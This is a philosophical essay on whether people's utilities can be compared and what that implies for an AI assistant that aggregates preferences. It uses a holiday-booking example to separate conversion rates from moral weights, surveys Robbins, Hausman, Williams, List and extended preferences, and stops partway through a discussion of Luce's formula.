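# What the objection to interpersonal comparisons of utility demands of an AI that aggregates people's preferences

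## The objection to comparing people and its three readings

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a statement that one person's utility, or gain in utility, is larger or smaller than another's. Utility here means a number representing how much a person prefers, wants or benefits from an outcome. Any government that taxes one group to help another relies on such comparisons, and economists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether they have any basis. The same dispute now concerns designers of AI systems. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that an algorithm whose decisions affect several people raises a problem of social choice, because someone has to decide how to reconcile preferences that diverge. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the case of language models,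 whose developers typically ask people which of two responses is better. This method works when the evaluators largely agree, but people from different backgrounds and cultures often do not.

Suppose an AI assistant must book one holiday for Ann and Bob to share. Ann ranks the mountains first, the lake second and the city last. Bob ranks them in reverse. No destination beats another in both rankings, so an assistant that acts only on unanimous preferences will never book anything. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help either, because every destination scores two. The assistant could toss a coin, but to choose on the merits it needs to know whether Ann would gain more from the mountains than Bob would lose by missing the city, and the rankings don't include that information.

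### Scales for one person and for two

Ordinal utility records only a ranking, so scores of 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same ordinal utility for Ann. Cardinal utility also records the relative size of the gaps within one person's ranking. If Ann found the lake exactly as good as a fair coin toss between the mountains and the city, the lake's score would be halfway between the other two, and 100, 2, 1 would be wrong. The zero and unit of a cardinal scale are still arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of Ann's numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the information they carry.

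Like utility scales, temperature scales have an arbitrary zero and unit, but anyone can convert 68 degrees Fahrenheit into 20 degrees Celsius because two thermometers can go into the same water. Kopec and Wang used this contrast in *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 2025 Harvard computer science lecture, to argue that the utilities of people with different preferences can't be converted so simply. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure to relate their units. That passage is the epigraph of *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026).

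One can compare people's levels of utility or their gains. "Bob would be worse off than Ann at the lake" compares levels, and a rule that protects whoever is worst off depends on such comparisons. "Bob would gain more from the city than Ann would lose" compares gains. An assistant that adds utilities needs to compare only gains, since adding a hundred to all of Bob's scores raises every destination's total equally and doesn't change which one it books. To compare gains, it must know how a unit of Bob's utility compares with a unit of Ann's.

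The assistant also needs to know what the units measure. Arthur Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), complained that some economists used "utility" interchangeably for satisfaction and desiredness, although people often desire things that then fail to satisfy them. Bob might want the city badly and be bored there by the second day. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* traces part of the controversy to changes in the word's meaning, from usefulness to satisfaction to preference. The classic statement of the objection concerned satisfaction, so we will assume for now that the assistant wants to compare satisfaction.

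### Two numbers inside one weight

Suppose too that the assistant has a cardinal scale for each traveller and plans to add them. It must first convert Bob's units into Ann's. The conversion rate, *c*, is the amount of the compared quantity in one unit on Bob's scale, relative to one unit on Ann's. If the quantity is satisfaction and *c* is 2, a unit on Bob's scale represents twice as much satisfaction as a unit on Ann's. The moral weight, *w*, is an ethical judgment about how much an equal amount of satisfaction counts when it is Bob's rather than Ann's. A designer who thinks the two should count alike sets *w* to 1. Another might raise it because Bob has had no holiday for years.

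The product is the effective weight, *k* = *c* × *w*. The assistant prefers the mountains to the city when

Ann's gain > *k* × Bob's loss,

with the gain and the loss each read off that person's own scale. The lake enters by the same arithmetic, and its chances depend on how high second place sits on each scale.

Only *k* affects the decision. A designer who believes that *c* is 2 and chooses a *w* of one half builds the same system as a designer who puts both at 1, and an auditor who sees only the bookings cannot tell which of them built it. The value of *c* also depends on the scale used for the scores. Multiplying all of Bob's scores by ten reduces *c* to a tenth of its value and leaves *w* unchanged. A *k* of 1 is therefore no evidence of equal treatment until one knows the scales. The economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of this kind in 1955, and *Welfarist Control Design*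 (2026), an engineering paper on systems that serve many agents, notes that interpersonal comparisons enter his formula through the weights. Such a weight is a *k*, which combines a factual and an ethical part in one number.

### What Robbins wrote

Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, gave the objection its best-known form in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was criticizing an argument for redistribution, which starts from the premise that the more income a person has, the less that person values another pound. Its proponents concluded that a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from the first to the second raises total utility. Robbins accepted that one person ranks the uses of a good and puts it to the most important first. But he thought nothing in economics justified moving from this claim about one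 person to a comparison between two people.

Robbins argued that if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A or watch what A does. But if they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from twice as much, asking does not settle the matter, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. Examining their bloodstreams would be, in his words, "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Neither A nor B can observe the other's mind by introspection.

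All of that is about evidence. Robbins even wrote that the assumptions behind the redistribution argument can never be verified, "whether they are true or false", which allows that they are one or the other. But in the same few pages he called the comparability of different people's experiences a "great metaphysical question", which sounds more like doubt about whether there is anything to know. He also called comparison "essentially normative", but by then he had changed the subject. He had been comparing his own satisfaction from spending sixpence on bread with the baker's satisfaction in receiving it, whereas the claim he judged normative was that A's preference stands above B's "in order of importance". Importance is already an evaluative notion, while satisfaction is not obviously one.

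His best example makes the same shift. A visitor from another civilisation asserts that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior one. Robbins wrote that we might call "his valuation" hateful but could not refute him. Yet the visitor has offered a conversion rate, a *c* of 10 if one scores people by income. A system with a *c* of 10 and a *w* of 1 would still give the lower caste exactly what a system with a *c* of 1 and a *w* of 10 would.

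In the preface to his second edition (1935), Robbins switched to the value reading, writing that comparisons involve "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact". He said he had left the disputed section unchanged apart from a few added remarks, but he had rewritten a sentence. In 1932 he wrote that in our hearts we do not believe men to be "equally capable of satisfaction", which is a claim about *c*. He changed this to say that we do not regard their satisfactions from similar means as "equally valuable", which is a claim about *w*.

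In *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, a history of how economists received Robbins's book, Scarantino argues that Robbins came to blur conventional judgments with value judgments between the two editions. But the phrase "essentially normative" already appears in the 1932 text, so the blurring was there from the start. Davis (1992) goes further in *Interpretation of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, arguing that scientists make value judgments whenever they prefer an elegant proof or apply Ockham's razor, and nobody mistakes those for ethical judgments. Interpersonal comparisons are therefore not normative just because they rest on convention, and Davis finds no further argument in Robbins that they are. Davis takes Robbins's real complaint to be that comparisons lack scientific standing, which seems right for the 1932 text.

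Robbins returned to the matter in 1938 in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a short reply to Roy Harrod in which he called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, an essay in the magazine of a free-market institute, quotes the reply at length. Robbins was a provisional utilitarian in politics, but he was troubled by the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons's remark that every mind is "inscrutable" to every other and that "no common denominator of feeling is possible". The first part of the remark is about knowledge, while the second could mean that no common unit exists. Robbins proposed only that economists who say a transfer raised social welfare should add that they are assuming equal capacity for satisfaction, and that the justification for this assumption is "more ethical than scientific".

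The philosopher Hilary Putnam later wrote that Robbins had persuaded the whole profession that comparisons are "meaningless". Mises Wire calls this a myth, and the 1938 comment bears this out, since Robbins wanted economists to keep making the comparisons and to declare the assumption behind them. Still, readers can find different objections in these texts without misreading them.

### What a perfect instrument would change

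Separating the objections is more useful than deciding which one Robbins held. One way to separate them is to ask what would change if an instrument correctly reported every fact there is about the satisfaction Ann and Bob would get from each destination.

On the meaninglessness reading, there is no fact about whose utility is greater. The instrument would fill in Ann's scale and fill in Bob's, and it would report nothing about how the two relate, because there is nothing to report. The target here is *c*. If no such number exists, no quantity of data will estimate it. To get this far from Robbins's evidence one needs an extra premise, which the logical positivists of his day supplied: a statement that no observation could check has no factual meaning. Someone who rejects the premise can accept everything Robbins wrote about blood tests and still think that Bob would, as a matter of fact,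 enjoy himself more. (Whether there is a fact to find may also depend on which quantity one compares.)

On the unknowability reading, there may be a fact, but no observation can reveal it. On this view the instrument would settle *c*, but nobody can build one or could tell that they had. Real instruments register blood, words or spending, and somebody has to assume how those relate to satisfaction. The most common early complaint against Robbins, as Scarantino recounts, was the practical one that his standards would leave economists unable to give policy advice. But some critics did address this version of the objection. Lindley Fraser replied in 1932 that judgments about other people are always uncertain to some degree and that social scientists can work with that uncertainty. Terence Hutchison proposed in 1938 to define comparison through people's observable reactions to stimuli. Fraser's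 answer is better because it replaces an impossibility with a margin of error, provided that some evidence bears on *c*. Hutchison made comparison testable by choosing a definition, so a sceptic can still ask whether the reactions track satisfaction.

On the normativity reading, weighing people against each other is a value judgment that facts alone cannot settle. The instrument would measure *c* but would not determine *w*. If it showed that Bob gets twice as much out of any holiday as Ann does, the question of whether the assistant should favour him on every trip would remain open. Robbins's clearest argument for this reading does not depend on his doubts about measurement. He wrote that even if economists could show that a policy increased total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out.

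The assistant still has a *k*, whatever its designer believes about the meaning of comparisons. If it adds utilities and books the mountains instead of the city, its *k* was below the ratio of Ann's gain to Bob's loss. A designer who accepts the meaninglessness reading has to regard *k* as entirely a decision, with no factual part to get right or wrong.

### Economists who would not compare and computer scientists who do

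Economists spent much of the following decades looking for ways around the problem. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, both former members of Robbins's circle, proposed approving a policy whenever the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In the holiday example, the assistant would ask whether Bob could pay Ann enough to make up for missing the mountains and still be glad to be in the city. Kaldor and Hicks left it to politics to decide whether the compensation was actually paid. Scarantino describes two faults in the test. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can approve a change and then approve its reversal, and Ian Little argued in 1950 that recommending whatever passes it is itself a value judgment.

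Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on rules that rank three or more options using only people's own rankings, with no comparisons between people. As *Welfarist Control Design* summarises the theorem, no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options without regard to the others, without making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen later showed that allowing some comparisons changes this limit. Even so, in August 2026 Caradonna and Raines reported a "broad consensus" among economists that any systematic method of comparing people needs normative judgments from outside. Their own theory builds a common unit from ordinal preferences, but they don't claim that it captures what anyone feels.

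Computer scientists, by contrast, habitually compare people's utilities. In *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) review fifteen years of work on how much is lost when a voting rule uses only rankings. In their opening example, half the voters prefer option a and half prefer b. The rankings are tied, so suppose the rule picks a. Suppose also that a's supporters barely care, with a utility of about one half for either option, while b's supporters have 1 for b and 0 for a. Then a delivers a third of the total utility that b would have delivered. Distortion is the worst such ratio a rule can produce. Calculating that ratio requires putting both halves of the electorate on one scale, which much of this literature does by making each voter's values sum to one. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) says of the assumption that people's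 utilities are comparable, "we take it for granted".

Kopec and Wang compare the two disciplines for their students, quoting the 2021 survey as saying that an "[interpersonally comparable]" cardinal structure of utility is rarely disputed. They added the words in square brackets. Anshelevich and colleagues had written only that the existence of cardinal utilities is rarely disputed, which is a claim about each person separately. They introduce the comparison between people later, when they define social welfare as the sum of utilities. The alignment protocols in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also maximise utilitarian welfare, subject to constraints such as limits on harm to individuals or groups. Adding people's utilities without specifying weights sets *k* to 1 for every pair of people, in whatever units the utilities were supplied.

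## Deciding what is to be compared

Even an assistant that adds utilities in whatever units it receives is adding amounts of something, and its designer has to decide what. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, calls this question "conceptually prior" to whether comparisons have any factual basis. The order matters in practice because designers can only use data to measure a quantity that exists.

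Some quantities are easy to compare. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, remarks that comparing people's incomes, or their access to health care, raises only practical difficulties, though income may not be what matters morally. An assistant that always booked the cheapest destination could easily compare Ann's savings with Bob's, but both might dislike the destination. The quantities people usually mean by utility are harder to compare. So far we have assumed that the assistant compares satisfaction. It could instead compare where each outcome sits in a person's preference ranking, or how strongly the person desires it.

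### Position in a ranking

The preference-satisfaction theory of well-being seems to suit an assistant that learns from preferences. According to this theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that the world is as they prefer, whatever they feel about it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *Mind* in 1995 that the theory can't supply the comparisons that morality needs.

Hausman took literally the economists' slogan that utility just represents preference. On this reading, a utility number only marks a place in a ranking. If the ranking is ordinal, gains can't be compared between people, since the gaps have no size even for one person. Comparing levels looks more promising. Ann might be better off than Bob if she is higher in her ranking than he is in his, but it is unclear what would make a place high. Counting the alternatives below it doesn't work, because the count depends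 on how one divides them up. Splitting "the city" into the city with rain and the city without moves everything Ann ranks above it up a place. Once the ranking includes gambles, there are infinitely many alternatives above and below any middle place. Even a workable count would depend on which outcomes Ann happens to have thought of, which has little to do with how well off she is.

That leaves three positions that two people's ordinal rankings have in common: the top, the bottom, and an undifferentiated middle. Hausman meant the ranking of everything a person has conceived of, not just the options on offer, so all three destinations are presumably in the middle for both Ann and Bob.

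A cardinal scale helps us compare people only if it has a top and a bottom. Without them, every outcome is infinitely far from both ends. Hausman thought that if the scale is bounded, the only correct way to compare people is to set each person's bottom at 0 and top at 1, then compare the fractions. Others have defended this rule as a way to treat people fairly, but his argument didn't appeal to fairness. He argued that if Ann and Bob are both at the very bottom, neither has any preference satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. Someone who says Ann's bottom is lower must be comparing something else, such as suffering.

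Comparing fractions of each person's range can give strange results. Suppose Ann can imagine anything from a palace in a private valley to years of torture, while the best Bob can imagine is a good hotel and the worst is a missed flight. Ann's preference for the mountains over the city might span a hundredth of her range, and Bob's opposite preference a tenth of his. An assistant that compares these fractions books the city, because Bob can imagine a narrower range of outcomes. Hausman admitted that his rule has awkward consequences like this, but he blamed them on the theory of well-being.

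In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply to Hausman that reused his title, Weintraub divided Hausman's argument into three premises: the 0-to-1 rule is the only way to compare preference satisfaction, the rule is unfair, and a conception of well-being that doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable. Weintraub held that Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail, and that the third, if correct, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

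The first premise is at least more plausible for the quantity Hausman defined than for any other. Rossi considers two people whose scores for some pair of options are both 0.5 on 0-to-1 scales, and notes that one may still prefer their favourite option ten times as intensely as the other prefers theirs. This is consistent with Hausman's claim, because Rossi is talking about the strength of a preference and Hausman about a place in a ranking. Readers who find Rossi's remark obvious already believe that wanting something involves more than where one ranks it.

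The second premise is easy to accept for a similar reason. Booking the city seems unfair because we doubt that Bob would really get more out of it, and that doubt is a judgment about some other quantity. A designer could keep the 0-to-1 rule and correct the unfairness through *w*, but would need the other quantity to set the size of the correction.

The third premise is the weakest. If nobody can find out whether Ann's pleasure exceeds Bob's, the theory that well-being consists in pleasure seems to fail Hausman's test too, and it would be odd to conclude that pleasure isn't good for people just because we have no instrument to measure it. But the designer doesn't need that premise, because the imagination example is already a good reason not to trade one person's position in a ranking against another's, whatever well-being turns out to be.

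### Strength of desire

People who plan a trip together usually compare how much each of them wants something. *Affect, desire and interpretation* (Williams 2023) opens with a smaller case of this kind, in which two friends want to exercise together but one prefers running and the other walking. Williams believes that the strengths of such preferences can be compared, and tries to explain what could make a comparison true.

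He starts with a deliberately simple theory, on which a person's desires are whatever makes sense of that person's choices. An interpretation of Bob assigns him degrees of belief and strengths of desire, and it is acceptable if each option he would choose has at least as high an expected utility as the alternatives. The zero and unit of his scale are arbitrary, so an interpretation that shifts or stretches all of Bob's desires together is also acceptable. Nothing in the theory links the interpretation of Bob to that of Ann. If Ann wants a walk more than Bob does on one acceptable pair of interpretations, we can raise Bob's desires until he wants it more, and the new pair is just as acceptable.

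On the simple theory, this conclusion is about the facts as well as the evidence. Having desires of a given strength consists only in passing the test, so when many interpretations pass, no further fact makes one of them right. Someone who thinks desires are real states behind choices would conclude only that choices don't fully reveal them.

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that interpersonal comparisons add nothing to explanations of behaviour. If two people want the same house and we rescale one person's utilities, we can predict what each will pay as well as before. But he thought comparisons had another basis, in how we interpret each other. To work out what Bob believes and wants, an interpreter has to assume that he largely shares her standards of consistency and many of her values. Otherwise she couldn't tell what his attitudes were about or make sense of their disagreements.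 So in attributing desires to Bob, she already relates them to her own, without having to choose a method for doing so.

This is a good argument that people must be alike in many ways to understand each other, but a weaker one about the intensity of their preferences. In a 1998 reply, reported in Gandjour's *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024), Weintraub objected that interpretation only forces us to give everyone's utilities the same interval, and it doesn't follow that we can compare the intensity of their preferences. Rossi similarly objected that the interpreter must suppose that Bob's desires have some strength, because strength helps to cause what he does, but needn't suppose that it is comparable with the strength of anyone else's. Rossi's later paper, *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2011), defends a more modest version of Davidson's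 argument, on which we can at least have justified beliefs about how people's preferences compare. As Gandjour describes it, this version relies on the belief that people in the same circumstances would form the same preferences. He notes that a full account would also have to compare people in different circumstances, as Ann in the mountains and Bob in the city are.

Williams's own theory also relies on interpretation, but gives the interpreter more guidance. The correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most reasonable, given their evidence and how they are disposed to act, and reasonable people keep their desires in proportion. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white. An interpreter could scale up all his desires until this preference was as strong as a preference for sitting in a warm room over dying under torture. That interpretation would still fit his choices,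 but it would make him absurd, so a more moderate one is better.

This method can produce the wrong comparison. Williams's test case has two men, Bob and Bob* (neither is our traveller). Bob hates running and, to varying degrees, most other things, while Bob* loves running and most other things. Their desires have the same pattern, but all of Bob*'s are shifted upwards, and their lives have been as similar as this allows. They therefore make the same choices, with Bob picking what he hates least and Bob* what he loves most. They have had the same sensory experiences and seem to have the same reasons for wanting things. The most reasonable interpretation then gives both men the same desires, although by stipulation Bob* wants nearly everything more.

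They differ in how their lives feel. Williams therefore requires an interpretation to fit facts about feeling as well, namely how pleasant or unpleasant a person finds each thing they believe. He then needs a principle connecting these feelings to desires. The philosopher Adam Pautz had suggested that pleasure in something gives a person a reason to desire it. Williams disagrees, because people often dislike hearing honest feedback that they want, and the sensible response is to let the frustration go, not to want the feedback less. His own principle requires only that the feeling and the desire match. A person ought not to take pleasure of a given strength in believing that something is so without having an intrinsic desire of the same strength for it. This leaves open whether the feeling or the desire should change when they don't match.

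If we interpret Bob* as having desires as weak as Bob's, they clash with his feelings throughout his life. If we interpret him as having stronger desires, they match his feelings, but some are stronger than their objects warrant. Williams gives priority to the match between desires and feelings, and so correctly assigns Bob* the stronger desires.

All the comparability in this solution comes from the feelings. Williams assumes that everyone's feelings lie in one shared space, with one dimension from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to aroused, much as one might assume that everyone's colour experiences fall within the same range. Without this assumption, we could rescale Bob*'s feelings along with his desires, and the original problem would return.

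The example also tests for a difference that doesn't matter to the holiday assistant. A uniform upward shift leaves every gain unchanged, so an assistant that adds utilities would treat Bob and Bob* alike. A better test would be a third man whose desires are twice as far apart as Bob's. Williams's method handles him easily if his feelings are also twice as far apart, but real feelings are less orderly. Williams discusses a campaigner, Sally, who cares far more about climate change than about people who cut in line, yet whose feelings about the two differ much less. He calls the mismatch irrational. He may be right, but an assistant that used Sally's feelings to set the scale of her desires would get a different scale depending on which of the two issues it used. Williams grants that his main case is artificially simple, and that it remains to be seen whether the solution works for ordinary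 people.

### Felt pleasure and distress

If feelings make desires comparable, the assistant could compare feelings directly. Greaves and Lederman (2016) note in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that a hedonist, who thinks well-being consists in pleasant experience, can also point to similarities between brains as a basis for comparison. But comparing feelings raises the old worry about whether we can know other minds, and List's paper is the most careful treatment of how far that worry goes.

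List imagines better evidence than anyone has. Suppose we know how Ann and Bob would choose between any two gambles, and we also have a signal, perhaps from their faces or neural activity, that is stronger the more a person gains from switching between two options. We can read the signal on the same scale for both. Even so, we could assume that all of Ann's pleasures are ten times as strong and that each unit of her pleasure adds a tenth as much to the signal, and we would predict exactly the same readings. The evidence is consistent with more than one comparison between Ann and Bob, so in List's terms it underdetermines the comparison.

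Underdetermination is a logical relation between a theory and some evidence. Indeterminacy is a stronger, metaphysical claim: the evidence underdetermines the comparison, and there is also no independent fact about which answer is true. List borrows the distinction from the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. A linguist who hears a speaker say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears can translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". If she adjusts her other translations to match, either choice will fit everything the speaker ever does. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, because he refused to posit facts that nobody could reach even in principle. But he also held that all possible observations underdetermine physics, and he didn't conclude that there are no physical facts. His argument about translation therefore needs an extra premise,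 and the step from Robbins's evidence to meaninglessness needs one of the same kind. Anyone who takes that step about comparisons of pleasure has to defend the premise.

Comparisons become testable once we add a bridge assumption that equal signals mean equal amounts of the compared quantity in different people. Suppose Ann's reading for a switch from the city to the mountains equals Bob's for the reverse switch. Under this assumption, their gains are equal. If the gain is 4 units on Ann's scale and 2 on Bob's, then *c* is 2, and the two cardinal scales determine every other comparison between them. Further readings could now contradict this value of *c*, but they could not confirm the bridge assumption, because any set of readings would also fit the story in which Ann's pleasures are ten times larger.

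List describes three attitudes to such an assumption. A realist thinks it is true. A pragmatist, such as Harsanyi, thinks good scientific method forbids us to suppose hidden differences between people who are alike in everything we can observe. A sceptic replies that method gives us no reason to suppose anything at all. Rossi makes the sceptic's case about strength of preference. A theory that leaves open how the strengths of two people's preferences compare explains their behaviour just as well as a theory that they are equal or a theory that they differ, and it needs fewer assumptions.

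That reply seems weaker when the quantity is a feeling. If Ann and Bob each feel pleasure of some intensity, a theory with no account of how those intensities compare is missing part of what it was supposed to describe, and simplicity isn't a good reason to leave it out.

List offers a second way to fix the comparison, which needs only choices between gambles. The designer picks two reference states, one of deprivation and one of plenty, and stipulates that moving from the first to the second is an equal gain for everyone. List acknowledges that this stipulation is normative. In our terms, it puts a value judgment where *c* should be. The judgment may be a good one, but an auditor should look for it under *w*.

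### Preferences about being someone else

Another proposal is to derive comparisons from preferences alone, by having people rank more than their own holidays. Ann, who prefers the mountains to the city, may also have a preference between being Ann, with Ann's tastes, in the mountains and being Bob, with Bob's tastes, in the city. This is called an extended preference, and the idea goes back to Harsanyi's work of 1953. If Ann ranks gambles over such alternatives consistently, the method that yields a cardinal scale for one person yields a single scale covering both travellers.

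One objection is that the question makes no sense, because Ann can't be Bob. Adler argues in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014) that an observer can't fully put herself in the place of someone whose attributes she couldn't acquire without becoming a different person. Gandjour mentions Adler's example of an observer born in 1980 who has to consider living in the first century BC.

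Greaves and Lederman have a convincing answer. They borrow a story from the philosopher John Perry, who is in a supermarket and knows that someone is spilling sugar, but not that it is him. When he realises that it is, he learns something about his own place in the world. Beliefs can be about one's place in the world, so preferences can be too. Ann also doesn't have to imagine that she might turn out to be Bob, since people who know that they will stay ill can still prefer to be well.

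The serious difficulties begin when people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought these differences would disappear if the alternatives were fully described. People's genes and upbringing cause their tastes, so if each alternative includes those causes, everyone should rank the alternatives alike. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejected the whole approach and argued that Harsanyi's reasoning confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman adapt an example of Broome's in which Olga values intellectual achievement over high earnings and Neil values high earnings more. Olga's upbringing may explain why she would rather be an academic, but it also explains why she would rather be an academic with academic tastes and an academic's upbringing than a banker with a banker's. Adding the causes to the description therefore doesn't change her preference,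 and Neil still disagrees with her.

For the holiday assistant, Ann's and Bob's extended preferences may therefore yield different values of *c*. Someone has to combine the two sets of extended preferences, and Arrow's problem arises again. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two alternatives shouldn't depend on the others.

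Combining them can also conflict with what people want for themselves. Suppose that the choice is between a week at the lake and a week at home, and that the two travellers have these extended preferences, with the best first:

| Ann's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|
| Being Bob at home | Being Ann at home |
| Being Ann at the lake | Being Bob at the lake |
| Being Ann at home | Being Bob at home |
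| Being Bob at the lake | Being Ann at the lake |

Ann and Bob would each rather go to the lake than stay at home, but each thinks the other's life would be better at home. If the assistant respects people's preferences about their own lives, it ranks each of them as better off at the lake. Both also rank being Ann at home above being Bob at the lake, and being Bob at home above being Ann at the lake. If the assistant respects those unanimous preferences as well, its ranking is circular. Ann at the lake is better off than Ann at home, who is better off than Bob at the lake, who is better off than Bob at home, who is better off than Ann at the lake.

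One could rule out such rankings by requiring everyone to accept each person's preferences about that person's own life. Greaves and Lederman argue that, under any available solution, the theory either overrides what people prefer for themselves, leaves most comparisons between people without an answer, or makes what is better for a person depend on preferences in an implausibly roundabout way. They conclude that someone who wants to explain well-being through preferences should find another basis for comparisons between people.

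### Which objection each quantity faces

The meaninglessness reading is correct about all positions between the top and bottom of an ordinal ranking, and about cardinal rankings without ends. If the cardinal rankings do have ends and Hausman's first premise holds, there is a right answer, and a designer who knew all of Ann's and Bob's preferences could calculate *c*. The normativity reading applies even then, because the designer would still have to explain why anyone should care about the result.

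Which reading of the objection applies to strength of desire depends on what a desire is. If a desire is only a pattern in someone's choices, the meaninglessness reading holds, and recording more choices won't change that. If Williams is right, there are facts about whose desire is stronger, and the unknowability reading is the one to worry about. Those facts depend on how people feel, so a designer who wants *c* needs evidence about feelings as well as choices.

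To apply the meaninglessness reading to felt pleasure and distress, one has to believe either that facts nobody can check don't exist, or that two people's feelings have no dimension in common. Both are hard to accept about pain. Few people would deny that there is a fact about whether someone with severe burns is suffering more than someone with a stubbed toe. Anyone who grants this is left with the unknowability reading, and has to ask how well supported the bridge assumption is.

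With extended preferences, there are facts about how Ann and Bob would each rank the two lives. Those facts don't determine a single *c* until somebody decides how to combine the rankings, so more data about either traveller would not remove the need for that decision.

A developer can also switch quantities without noticing, by fitting numbers to people's choices and then describing the system as maximising happiness. The choices might support a claim about each person's preferences, but the comparison between people is now about happiness, which nobody has measured.

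## What people's choices leave open

Suppose the holiday assistant has watched Ann and Bob for years and can predict every choice either would make when travelling alone. It still can't work out the effective weight *k*, and watching them for longer wouldn't help. The obstacle is mathematical and applies whether the assistant is comparing satisfaction or strength of desire.

### Three bookings from the same two scales

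The assistant can build a cardinal scale for each traveller by offering gambles. It gives Ann's favourite, the mountains, a score of 1 and the city a score of 0. It then offers her either the lake for certain or a gamble between the mountains and the city, and varies the odds until she is indifferent between the lake and the gamble. If that happens at a 60% chance of the mountains, the lake scores 0.6. Bob's scale runs from 0 for the mountains to 1 for the city. He is indifferent at a 70% chance of the city, so his score for the lake is 0.7. The assistant chose 0 and 1 for convenience, so the matching scores of 1 don't mean that Ann would get as much from the mountains as Bob would from the city.

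To pick a destination, the assistant adds Ann's score to *k* times Bob's. The mountains get 1, the lake gets 0.6 + 0.7*k*, and the city gets *k*. The mountains win when *k* is below 4/7, the lake wins when *k* is between 4/7 and 2, and the city wins when *k* is above 2.

| Destination | Total if *k* = 0.5 | Total if *k* = 1 | Total if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Lake | 0.95 | **1.3** | 2.7 |
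| City | 0.5 | 1 | **3** |

From the rankings alone, the assistant would know only that the lake is somewhere between the ends of each scale. A compromise like this can win only if its two scores add up to more than 1, so if Ann had scored the lake 0.3 and Bob 0.4, it would lose at every *k*. The gambles show that the lake wins if *k* is between 4/7 and 2, but they don't show where *k* lies.

### Why a longer record doesn't help

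Under one hypothesis about satisfaction, a unit on Bob's scale represents as much satisfaction as a unit on Ann's, so the conversion rate *c* is 1. Under another, it represents three times as much, so *c* is 3. If the designer gives equal satisfaction equal moral weight, *k* equals *c*, and the assistant should book the lake under the first hypothesis and the city under the second.

Both hypotheses attribute the same satisfaction to Ann, so they make the same predictions about her. The second triples all of Bob's amounts. That doesn't change their order, so he still prefers the city to the lake and the lake to the mountains. It doesn't change his choices among gambles either. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Tripling every outcome's value triples the expected value of every gamble, so the best gamble is still the best.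 (Adding a constant to all his values would also make no difference, since it would raise every gamble by the same amount.)

The two hypotheses therefore predict the same choices whenever Ann or Bob chooses alone, so more observations of such choices couldn't distinguish between them. The same argument works for any positive number in place of three, so the record is consistent with every positive value of *c*. The record doesn't determine the moral weight *w* either, because *w* concerns how the assistant should treat Ann and Bob, which neither of them has to decide when travelling alone.

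If the assistant has only Bob's ranking, any increasing transformation of his scores would fit it, whereas his choices among gambles permit only a positive rescaling and a shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies assumptions about utility by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. If each person's scale can be stretched separately, we can still say that Bob's gain from mountains to lake is 0.7 of his gain from mountains to city, but not that either gain is larger than one of Ann's.

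Jevons made this point in 1871, in a passage that Narens and Luce (1983) quote at length in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another and we could never discover it, provided that the difference was "in a like ratio in all directions". The proviso is essential because if Bob were more susceptible only to cities, he would take worse odds to get to one, and the assistant would detect the difference.

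The proof holds whether the two hypotheses describe different facts or the same facts in different units, so it doesn't show whether interpersonal comparisons of utility are meaningless or just unknowable.

### Looking for a unit inside the choices

People's choices might themselves supply a common unit of utility, but more than one unit may fit. Caradonna and Raines look for a change that adds the same fixed amount to everyone's utility, whatever else is going on. An extra pound would do if both travellers' willingness to trade pounds for other things never varied with how many pounds they had. Suppose Ann would give up £300, or three days of leave, to have the mountains instead of the city, and Bob would give up £900, or three days of leave, for the reverse. Bob's gap is three times Ann's in pounds, so an assistant that adds pounds books the city. The gaps are equal in days of leave, so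 an assistant using that unit books the lake. Both units describe the choices correctly. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units that fit requires further economic or normative reasons.

Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, tried to find a unit within each person's own preferences. He considered how people value receiving two things together, and allowed the utility of the pair to differ from the sum of its parts:

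*U*(*x* and *y*) = *U*(*x*) + *U*(*y*) + δ × *U*(*x*) × *U*(*y*).

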